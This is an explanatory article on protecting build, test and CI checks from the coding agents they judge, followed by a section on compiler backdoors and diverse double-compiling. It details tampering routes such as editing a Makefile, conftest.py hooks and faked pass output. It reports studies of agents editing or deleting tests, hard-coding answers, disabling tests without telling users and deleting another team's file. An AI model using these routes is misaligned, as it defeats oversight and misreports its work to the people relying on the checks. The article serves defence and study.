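# Keeping build, test and CI checks out of reach of the AI agents they judge

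## When an agent can change the check on its own work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Software teams judge its work partly by automatic checks, in which a server builds the changed program, runs its tests and reports a pass or fail. The scripts, tests and settings for these checks usually sit in the same repository (the shared, versioned store of a project's files) as the program, so an agent with permission to edit the program can often edit the checks too.

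Automatic checking is much older than AI agents. Make, which runs a project's build and test commands from a file of rules, dates from the 1970s, and developers still use it. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* (Gazzillo, 2026) distinguishes pipeline code, which automates the work of producing software, from program code, which ends up in the product. The two can share a programming language and a folder. Anyone who can edit pipeline code also gains indirect access to the machine that runs it, even if that machine is well defended against outsiders.

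### From edit to merge

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a source file and proposes merging the change. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. The service starts a machine, copies the proposed version onto it and runs the commands listed in a workflow file, which on GitHub is stored under `.github/workflows`. Some commands do the work directly, while others call a script, a test or a linter (a program that scans code for likely faults) kept in a separate file, as Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* describes.

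The build step reads the source code, runs a compiler and writes a program. The test step runs that program against the test files. A test runner then writes a report and finishes with an exit code, which by convention is zero for success. The CI service turns the exit code into a green or red mark, and many projects require a green mark before merging. The whole chain, including the machine and the channel that carries the result, is the verification pipeline, and its output is the verdict.

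In symbols:

v = V(x; e)

Here x is the submission, e is everything else that determines the result, and V is the procedure that produces the verdict v from x and e. Developers use v to learn about x, which works only while e is what they think it is. The check is anchored only if neither the agent's actions nor running x can alter e.

It is easy to overlook that most tests execute the submitted code, so an agent "keeps acting through that code after it stops working", as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) put it in *Who Grades the Agent?*, a study of how to grade coding agents securely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) calls a default check with pytest, the common Python test runner, leaky because pytest both executes code and loads files that the model supplied.

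A pass is weaker evidence of good work when the agent may have altered the check. The strength of that evidence is the probability that good work passes divided by the probability that bad work passes. If tests pass all good work and 5% of bad work, the ratio is 20. If the agent alters the check to get a pass in one of every ten cases where its work would have failed, bad work passes 14.5% of the time and the ratio drops to about 7. If it does so every time, the ratio is 1, and a pass is no evidence that the work is good. Measured rates of tampering vary widely between models and tasks, and it is impossible to tell from the verdict alone which rate applies.

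The agent's motive does not matter here. NIST, the US standards institute, treats cheating on an evaluation as a violation of the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent, because either way the score no longer measures what the evaluation was designed to measure.

### What lies within reach

An agent's reach is everything it can alter, directly or through code it writes that something else later runs. The definition is a closure, meaning a set that one builds by applying a rule until nothing new appears:

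1. Start with R₀, the set of items the agent can write directly.
2. Find every process that executes an item already in the set, or takes instructions or settings from one. Add whatever that process can write.
3. Repeat until a pass through step 2 adds nothing. The result is the reach, R.

The check is anchored when R contains no part of e.

An agent might have write access to a whole repository except its workflow file, which the maintainers have locked. The workflow runs `make test`, which executes the commands listed under the "test" rule in a file called the Makefile. Those commands run the project's test suite, but the agent can edit the Makefile. It replaces them with `true`, a standard command that does nothing and reports success. On the next run, the locked workflow calls Make, Make exits with zero, and the mark turns green even though no tests ran.

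The workflow file is unchanged, so a reviewer who guards only that file sees nothing wrong. The Makefile, however, belongs to R₀. Make follows the Makefile's instructions and produces the exit code, so the exit code enters the closure one step later. The exit code is part of e, so the check is within the agent's reach.

Security researchers know this pattern from human attackers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes in its entry *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) between editing the CI configuration and injecting code into files the configuration refers to, such as makefiles, scripts, unit tests and linters. Gazzillo describes a real attack of the second kind, in which the intruder got around reviews of the configuration file by modifying a deployment script.

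Suppose the maintainers now lock the Makefile and the test files as well, which is the obvious first remedy. Three further routes remain.

The first way an agent can change the check is through dependencies, the outside packages that the program and its tests need. If a list in the repository names the packages to install, the agent can add one or change a version, and the new code runs on the CI machine. MITRE ATT&CK records a hacking group that planted fake dependencies in JavaScript packages so that its code would run on CI systems during installation. An agent can also change the tools already on the machine. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Houlamy and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a download utility. When the test setup later called that utility, it installed a modified test runner that reported success whether or not the task was done.

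An agent can also change the result of a check through test fixtures, the files that tests read, such as sample inputs, stored expected outputs and shared setup code. If a test is locked but its file of expected values is not, the agent can make the test pass by rewriting those values. Pytest also automatically loads a setup file named `conftest.py`. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a submission can add such a file with a hook that overwrites each test's outcome, so the reported results are false even though the tests are correct. Fixtures can also be used to tamper with the build. Gazzillo recounts how the attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor hid malicious code in files that looked like data for compression tests, then changed the build step to unpack the code and link it into the library.

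Even with the Makefile, tests, packages and fixtures locked, the submitted code can still falsify the test results. It runs during the test step, often with permission to write wherever the test runner writes, and it can replace the report or print lines in the format of a pass. The SWE-bench grading program reads its verdict from the test log. Houlamy and colleagues point to a code comment in which its developers acknowledge that a submission can print passing lines. The program catches this only if the test command also exits with an error. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe an agent's edit in which two lines, among many harmless ones, overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before it is saved.

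Tracing such routes by hand is laborious in a real pipeline. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) automates the job for agent benchmarks. Its tool draws a graph whose nodes are files and components and whose edges are the operations one node can perform on another. It marks the nodes the agent controls and spreads the mark along the edges until it reaches something that affects the score. The tool found 77% to 100% of the complete exploit routes that human annotators had identified in three benchmarks. It used only the task files, before any agent ran, and the results were pooled over five trials.

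A graph of this kind shows what an agent could do. Some agents do the work honestly even when a route is open, so Zheng and colleagues record exposure and use separately. For a project deciding whether to rely on a green mark, exposure is a problem even if the agent doesn't use the route, because the mark's credibility then depends on the agent's conduct.

### The reference monitor

A similar problem arose in computer security half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be able to write and run their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a malicious user in this position could "subvert through programming the mechanism upon which security depends". Physical security could not prevent this, because the user already had legitimate access.

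The report's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. One can write the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In the Makefile example, the cell for the agent and the exit code would be empty, but the agent still controls the exit code through Make. A matrix of direct permissions therefore understates what an agent can control unless someone also traces these indirect routes.

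Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism, and the Makefile example can fail each of them.

The check must always be invoked. The example fails this requirement because the locked workflow runs on every proposal but only calls Make, and after the agent's edit no test runs. Anderson concluded from this requirement that if the mechanism is suspended for some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. By that rule, the Makefile, the test runner and every package that can write the result are parts of the check, whatever folder they are in.

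The mechanism must also be tamper-proof, since a check that an agent can alter offers no security. The original example fails this requirement because the agent can edit the Makefile. Even if the Makefile is locked, the agent can still tamper with the fixtures, the packages and the result file.

Lastly, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of a system that failed this requirement was GCOS III, an operating system with between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. Much of it ran with memory checks switched off, which made all of that code part of the security apparatus, and nobody could examine it exhaustively. Anderson did not think attacking a system could replace this analysis. Teams hired to break in could reveal flaws, but if they failed, the system's security remained unknown.

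This third requirement applies to what is now called the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a check to mean anything. For a CI job, this includes the operating system, the software that isolates one job from another, the compiler, the test runner and the CI service. Houlamy and colleagues cite an incident of July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container (an isolated compartment on a shared machine) and take full control of the machine. Locking the test files on that machine would not have protected the check. Anderson had already listed the compiler among the things to certify or check independently before Ken Thompson made the danger famous with his 1984 demonstration of a compiler with a hidden backdoor.

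### Three causes of a false pass

A reference monitor controls who can access the check, but it doesn't affect whether the check tests for the right thing. There are three reasons a submission can pass without doing its task.

In tampering, the agent changes e so that a submission that would have failed the original check passes the altered one. With a weak test, e is intact but accepts work that falls short of the task. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens (word fragments) in a dataset, but the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. In the study by Houlamy and colleagues, an attacking agent wrote a file with every number below ten million. With a leaked answer, e is also intact, but x contains information from e. If the tests check that a new language feature turns "abcdef" into "ace", an agent that has seen the expected value can hard-code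 "ace" without building the feature.

All three are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in ways its designers did not intend. Terminology varies. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, uses "solution contamination" for leaked answers and "grader gaming" for exploiting a gap in the scoring. The second term covers both tampering and weak tests, which is unfortunate because they need different remedies.

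Moving the check out of the agent's reach stops tampering but not leakage. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) separated the two in a small experiment. It gave agents three machine-learning tasks and scripted a tampering attack that rewrote the scoring code and a leakage attack that read the held-out test data during training. Each row of the table covers 120 runs for each of two small language models, which had identical results.

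| Defence | Rewriting the score succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed by a protected copy of the code | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Benchmark designers already use both remedies. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of larger programming tasks, restores all test files to their original state before grading. It also deletes the later project history, where an agent could find the solution.

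Neither measure strengthens a weak test. Houlamy and colleagues built a grader that keeps the expected answers and the verdict outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and set a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, to defeat it on 180 tasks. Of the model's 307 completed attempts, 64 passed without solving the task. None exploited a flaw in the grader. Weak tests inherited from the original benchmarks accounted for 47, answers already public for 12, and mistakes in converting the tasks for 2. In the last 3, the submitted code took over the program that ran the tests and supplied acceptable outputs without the implementation the task required. This was partly tampering, but the code passed because its outputs met the conditions for acceptance, and only stricter conditions would have stopped it.

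Zheng and colleagues reached a compatible result from recorded agent runs. They sorted weaknesses into seven kinds and asked what each of six isolation measures would have removed. For four of the kinds, running the grader in a separate environment removed the weakness in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. It also stopped some leaks, because answer files moved out of the agent's workspace along with the grader. None of the measures helped with two kinds: acceptance criteria that did not capture the task, and graders that count a crash or a timeout as a pass. Both are faults in how the grader interprets a result, so moving the grader does not fix them.

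## How often coding agents tamper with tests and scoring code

To measure how often agents tamper, researchers give them programming tasks, leave the tests or scoring code within reach, and check afterwards what each agent did. Studies that counted tampering separately from other cheating, on tasks an agent could solve honestly, found it in fewer than one run in ten, and one study found it in fewer than one in a hundred. When the tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution had to fail, several leading models of 2025 cheated on about half the tasks or more, some of them mainly by editing the tests. Many published figures for "cheating" are hard to compare with either result because they also include hard-coded answers, leaked solutions and other misconduct.

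### Detecting tampering

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a setting in which tampering is easy. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each one, an agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could view, edit and run all four files. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The researchers report these separately, since some are almost impossible to pass honestly.

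The researchers used three detectors. The first was held-out tests, which the agent never sees. They set aside 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them once the agent had finished. Code that just repeats the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. Fourteen submissions from three commercial agents fitted that pattern. Seven were reward hacks, and three used heuristics, meaning partial methods that give the right answer on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests failed to catch another three heuristic solutions, which passed every test, visible and hidden.

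Another detector was an LLM judge, a language model that reads the problem and the finished solution, then labels the solution a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed no reward hacks. It made four errors on the ambiguous problems, where people can reasonably disagree about the label. Gabor and colleagues concluded that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added little.

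The judge does not read the test files, though, so it can miss tampering that leaves no trace in the solution. A check that flags any edit or deletion of those files would catch this, but it does not show why a file changed. Google's agent deleted the test script in several runs, always after a correct solution had passed, probably because training had taught it to clean up its temporary files. The researchers classed this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

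Cheating is easier to judge on contest problems, which fit in one file, than on larger projects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested judges on both. It changed tests to contradict the written specification, for example by demanding the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as a cheat without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour. Claude models that judged the records of these passes caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case that the judge missed, the agent had excused its departure from the specification as "backward compatibility".

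Efroni (2026) says in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection may be unreliable too. The benchmark plants exploits in its tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses them.

### Tampering on solvable tasks

The commercial agents in EvilGenie were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives their results on the 145 unambiguous problems.

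| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The 0.7% for edited test files is a single run out of 435. In that run, Gemini CLI's first attempt to run the tests failed, and in its recorded reasoning it attributed the failure to how the script handled input and output. Its edit also removed the time limit, so Gabor and colleagues counted it as a reward hack, even though the finished program passed the original script. Held-out tests could not have revealed the edit because the program was correct.

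The agents had full access to the tests on the nine ambiguous problems. None edited a test file, but Codex hard-coded the expected answers into its solutions on four problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

Tampering was more frequent in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which studied larger tasks. The team, which develops Alibaba's language models, examined how one of them, Qwen-Turbo, behaved on its training tasks, which came from real GitHub projects. An automated review sorted the runs by behaviour, and one run could show several behaviours.

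| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
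| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| All runs | | 59.99% |

A test oracle supplies the correct answer, and an evaluation harness runs the tests. The oracle category covers weakened tests, rewritten expected outputs and skipped tests, but the Qwen Team's example is an agent that added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. The harness category covers CI settings, time limits, test selection and dependency versions, the last of which a programmer may have good reason to change. These rates therefore measure how often agents touched the tests or the harness, and deliberate cheating was presumably rarer.

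Multiplying the two columns shows that about 1.7% of all runs altered a test oracle and passed, and about 3.4% altered the harness and passed, which puts those passes in doubt. Altering the harness turned at most about 8% of otherwise failing runs into passes. This limit assumes that every pass in the harness group depended on the alteration, but some of those agents had probably fixed the bug as well.

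### Whether tampering paid off

Runs with tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that hardening its training environments had reduced the advantage of tampering. It describes two measures, removing later commits from the project's history and cutting network access for tasks that do not need it. Both keep solutions away from the agent, but neither protects test files. A grader that runs its own copy of the tests would make many edits to the tests useless, and this may well have contributed to the low pass rates. The study did not compare these results with attempts at the same tasks without such protection.

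The other explanation is that agents tamper when they are stuck. A hard task would then cause both the tampering and the failure, even if the tampering helped a little. Faulty tasks could have the same effect, because an agent given a mistaken test has a reason to edit it and is unlikely to pass. In a related dataset, the Qwen Team found that tasks no run had solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions.

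The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing runs of the same task with and without tampering, or repeating the tasks with the protection removed. The correlation between tampering and success was also weak, at −0.05 for the oracle and −0.11 for the harness on a scale from −1 to 1. The lower pass rates are therefore little evidence that tampering had stopped helping agents pass.

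Retrieving a leaked solution was clearly associated with success, at 72.34%. The Qwen Team responded with a monitor that checks the record of each run, including commands, network requests and file edits. It mainly searches for this kind of retrieval, such as opening the original project's fix. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, each match reduced the reward. The team kept adding patterns as the model found new shortcuts.

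The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Training with the monitor cut the average share of runs that passed but triggered the monitor from 28.57% to 0.56%, and raised the share that passed without triggering it from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so choosing by pass rate alone would have favored the model that cheated more.

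Leaked solutions probably account for most of that drop, so it is weak evidence about tampering. The same monitor was also used both to penalize the model during training and to measure the result. If the model had learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, the monitor would have counted the resulting passes as clean.

### When the tests contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues made impossible versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the wrong test appears alongside the original and contradicts it. Agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and never to modify the tests.

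GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. Rates were much lower on contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off set.

Only some of this cheating involves tampering with the test files. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, which suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 edited tests on roughly two tasks in five. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods. Editing tests accounted for more than 14% of their cheats, and so did each of three methods that leave the test files untouched: writing special cases for particular tests, redefining what counts as equal, and keeping track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers.

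Gabor and colleagues object that many of the test edits in ImpossibleBench corrected a mistaken test, which is arguably desirable even though the agents were told not to edit the tests. That is a fair point about how to judge the agent, but the code still passed the agent's version of the test instead of the maintainers'.

### Broader counts of cheating

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on longer tasks, such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. It uses fixed rules to flag exploits from each run's record of commands and file accesses. In a manual check of 100 runs, three of the 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit.

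Six kinds of behaviour count as exploits. Besides tampering, these are:

- using leaked information
- forging or skipping required steps
- gaming the output format or a substitute measure
- fitting code to visible checks
- disrupting the grader, for instance by crashing it

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two most common kinds of exploit were forged or skipped steps (31%) and leaked information (24%), so tampering made up at most about a quarter. Tampering was the most common kind for o3, which had a total exploit rate of 11.8%. A grader outside the agent's environment scores correctness separately, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

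In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

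By Faisal's account, the tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This did damage but did not alter any tests. A score of 62.8% therefore does not mean that the model tampered with scoring in 62.8% of its runs.

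Benchmarks may also tempt agents to cheat in ways that everyday work does not. In *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring or review, and about 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success. Some of these agents reasoned that they should not disable tests, then disabled them anyway without telling the user. The 2% figures also cover behaviour such as merging changes without permission, so the rate for disabled tests alone must be lower.

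### Why the rates differ

The same model can cheat far more often on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7% of EvilGenie's unambiguous problems and 44% of its ambiguous ones, where honest solutions often could not pass.

The effect of task difficulty is less clear. Thaman made harder variants of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0% to 1.8%, although an increase that small could be chance. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because Thaman made only honest solutions harder, whereas ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, and an agent may need to understand a complicated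 project even to cheat on it.

Agents seem to cheat more on open-ended work than on narrowly defined work. Across 17 models and 38 tasks, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on task-specific programming tasks (*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*).

Restricting agents' access also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and restored any modified files before scoring, editing the tests no longer worked, but special-casing and the other methods still did. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks. Thaman combined several measures, including protected scoring files, stricter output checks and less access to stray data. Together they reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%,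 while task success fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Instructions can reduce cheating greatly or hardly at all. On the conflicting contest problems, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help worked better on these tasks. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

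Prompts can also backfire. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Rogero (2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR. Reward hacking occurred in 95% of runs when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended, compared with 80% under the original prompt.

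How often agents cheat also depends on what they know about the acceptance rule and their teammates' conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rates measured on agents working alone may therefore underestimate cheating in teams that share results.

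Exploit rates differ between models partly because of training. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and initial training. The one then trained mainly on worked examples had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while the one trained with reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

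Whether stronger models cheat more is less certain. Rogero reports mixed results. Zhong and colleagues found that cheating rose with capability except among Claude models, while the code-editor company Cursor found that it rose except among GPT models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend over time, even after adding newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but those models may now cheat on harder problems than the ones in Gabor and colleagues' benchmark.

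The reported rate of tampering depends on how tampering is defined. If Gabor and colleagues had counted deleted test scripts, Gemini CLI's rate would have been 4.1% instead of 0.7%. Counting the use of leaked solutions can change the rate even more. Rogero cites a Cursor review of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 Max runs on SWE-bench Pro, in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution, though the agents in those runs may never have touched a test.

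Most of these figures also leave out any cheating the detectors missed. Thaman treats the measured exploit rates as lower bounds because the rules may not detect new strategies. In CAISI's review of past runs, staff confirmed each successful cheat by hand, but CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed others.

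## Hidden changes in compilers and how a second compiler exposes them

Most of the tampering described so far left a trace in a file that a reviewer could open, such as an edited test or a deleted script. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable file (a binary), can carry a change that appears in no source file. Security researchers have known this since the early 1970s, and they eventually found a way to expose such changes using a second compiler that had no part in building the first.

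### Thompson's three steps

The Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained the attack in three steps.

It begins with a program that prints its own source code. The trick is to store the program's text in a string with a gap in it, then print the string with a copy of itself in the gap. The programmer Russ Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line example in Python:

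```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

Here `%r` marks the gap and `%%` is an ordinary percent sign. The last command fills the gap with a quoted copy of `s`, so the output is the same line. Thompson pointed out that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with itself.

A compiler can keep a behaviour after the source line that created it is gone. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next. Suppose its developers want to add `\v`, a symbol for the vertical tab character, to the language. The natural source line would return `\v` whenever the input contains `\v`, but the existing compiler rejects that line because `\v` is not yet legal C. So the developers write `11`, the character's number, compile the source and install the result. The installed compiler now translates `\v`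 into 11, so they can replace `11` with `\v` in the source. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

The attack combines these two ideas. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler. The first detects the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and makes the compiled version accept an extra password known to the attacker. The second detects the compiler's own source and uses the self-printing trick to insert both pieces into the new binary. The attacker compiles the altered compiler, installs it and restores the original source. After that, using the installed binary to rebuild the compiler from clean source produces another altered compiler, and using it to rebuild `login` produces a version with the back door.

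Thompson's original code for this attack is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Cox obtained it from Thompson and ran it on an emulated copy of Unix's Sixth Edition. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. When Cox used the altered compiler to compile the clean source, the result was also 12,918 bytes. After rebuilding both the compiler and `login` from clean source, Cox could still log in to the administrator's account with the attacker's password. In a version for the modern Go compiler, the version-control tool showed no changes to the source, but a program written to print "hello, world" printed "backdoored!" instead.

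In the 1970s Thompson had got another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. According to Cox's reconstruction, the group noticed the compiler growing only because a bug in Thompson's change added an extra zero byte each time the compiler compiled itself. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism, but Thompson recalled in 2023 that they never found out what it was. Some other accounts hold that nobody ever detected the change.

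Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, but could not find the reference. The critique was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), by two Air Force officers. They had considered trap doors, or hidden ways in, that an attacker adds directly to a binary. These don't appear in the source, but recompiling the system removes them. A trap door in the compiler puts them back at every recompilation. The compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the Multics core, was itself written in PL/I, so its trap door could also reinsert itself whenever the compiler was recompiled. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection much more important than any individual flaw they had found.

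### Why ordinary inspection fails

Several remedies look adequate at first. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation, explains why they fail.

Reviewers who read the source find nothing because the change is not there. Recompiling doesn't help either, since the altered compiler does the recompiling.

Reviewers could examine the binary with a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, but its output is unreliable if the disassembler was compiled with the altered compiler. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration altered the disassembler to hide the added code. The attack code that Cox ran also hides itself. It normally adds lines to the source text as the compiler reads it, but it adds nothing when a programmer has the compiler print the text at that stage, so the printout looks clean.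 Even with reliable tools, a full-size compiler has far too much machine code for people to review thoroughly at every release.

Testing is unlikely to reveal the change because the hidden code acts only on a few particular inputs. The altered `login` works correctly for everyone who does not type the attacker's password.

Compiler developers also use a self-rebuilding test, in which they compile the compiler with itself, compile it again with the result, and check that the last two binaries are identical. This catches many accidental errors, but an altered compiler can pass by copying its alteration into each new binary. Cox's altered compiler reproduced itself bit for bit from clean source this way.

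The remaining idea is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler and compare the two binaries. But even compilers without hidden changes choose different machine instructions for the same source, so the binaries will differ anyway. Telling whether the difference matters would require determining whether two different programs always behave alike. That problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve it for every pair of programs.

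### Compiling twice

Compiling a second time gets around this obstacle. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), a 2005 conference paper, named the method, justified it in detail and gave its first public demonstration. Wheeler's dissertation added formal proofs and extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler or an older version of themselves.

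Diverse double-compiling (DDC) involves two compilers and two source texts:

- A is the suspect compiler binary.
- sA is the source that A supposedly came from.
- sP is the source of A's parent, P, the compiler that supposedly built A. It is often an older version of sA, and sometimes identical to it.
- T is the second compiler, which must be able to compile sP.

If c(s, X) stands for the binary that compiler X produces from source s, the procedure is:

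1. Repeat the process that supposedly produced A and check that the result is A. This is a control, since a process that cannot be repeated with the original tools will not give the same result with T.
2. Compile the parent's source with T: stage 1 = c(sP, T).
3. Compile the suspect compiler's source with stage 1: stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1).
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

T and P don't need to generate identical code for this to work. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists the belief that they do among the most persistent misconceptions. The test never compares T's own output, stage 1, with A.

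Stage 1 and P are different files, but both are translations of sP, so they should do the same things when they run. Wheeler illustrates this with a small C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Likewise, stage 1 and P should produce the same compiler when given sA as input. P's output is supposed to be A, and stage 1's output is stage 2, so stage 2 should be identical to A.

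T can even generate code for another kind of processor. Suppose sP is the source code of a compiler that generates x86 code, and T compiles it for the Motorola 68000. Stage 1 will run only on the 68000, but it will still generate x86 code because that is what sP specifies.

When a compiler builds itself, sP and sA are the same source. Stage 1 and stage 2 are both compiled from that source, so they should behave alike. Their machine code differs because T generated stage 1 and stage 1 generated stage 2.

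Wheeler's main proof shows that a match means A corresponds to sA, in the sense that A does exactly what sA specifies. In outline, it runs:

1. T translates sP accurately, so stage 1 does exactly what sP specifies.
2. sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately, so stage 2 does exactly what sA specifies.
3. If A and stage 2 contain the same bits, A also does exactly what sA specifies.

This argument does not depend on how A was made. Nobody runs A to produce stage 1 or stage 2, so a hidden change in A cannot affect them.

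Comparing stage 2 with A would be of little use if compilers without hidden changes rarely produced a match. Another of Wheeler's proofs shows that the two must be identical if A came from the stated sources and a few further conditions hold. An automated theorem prover found the proofs, and a separate program checked every step.

### A worked example

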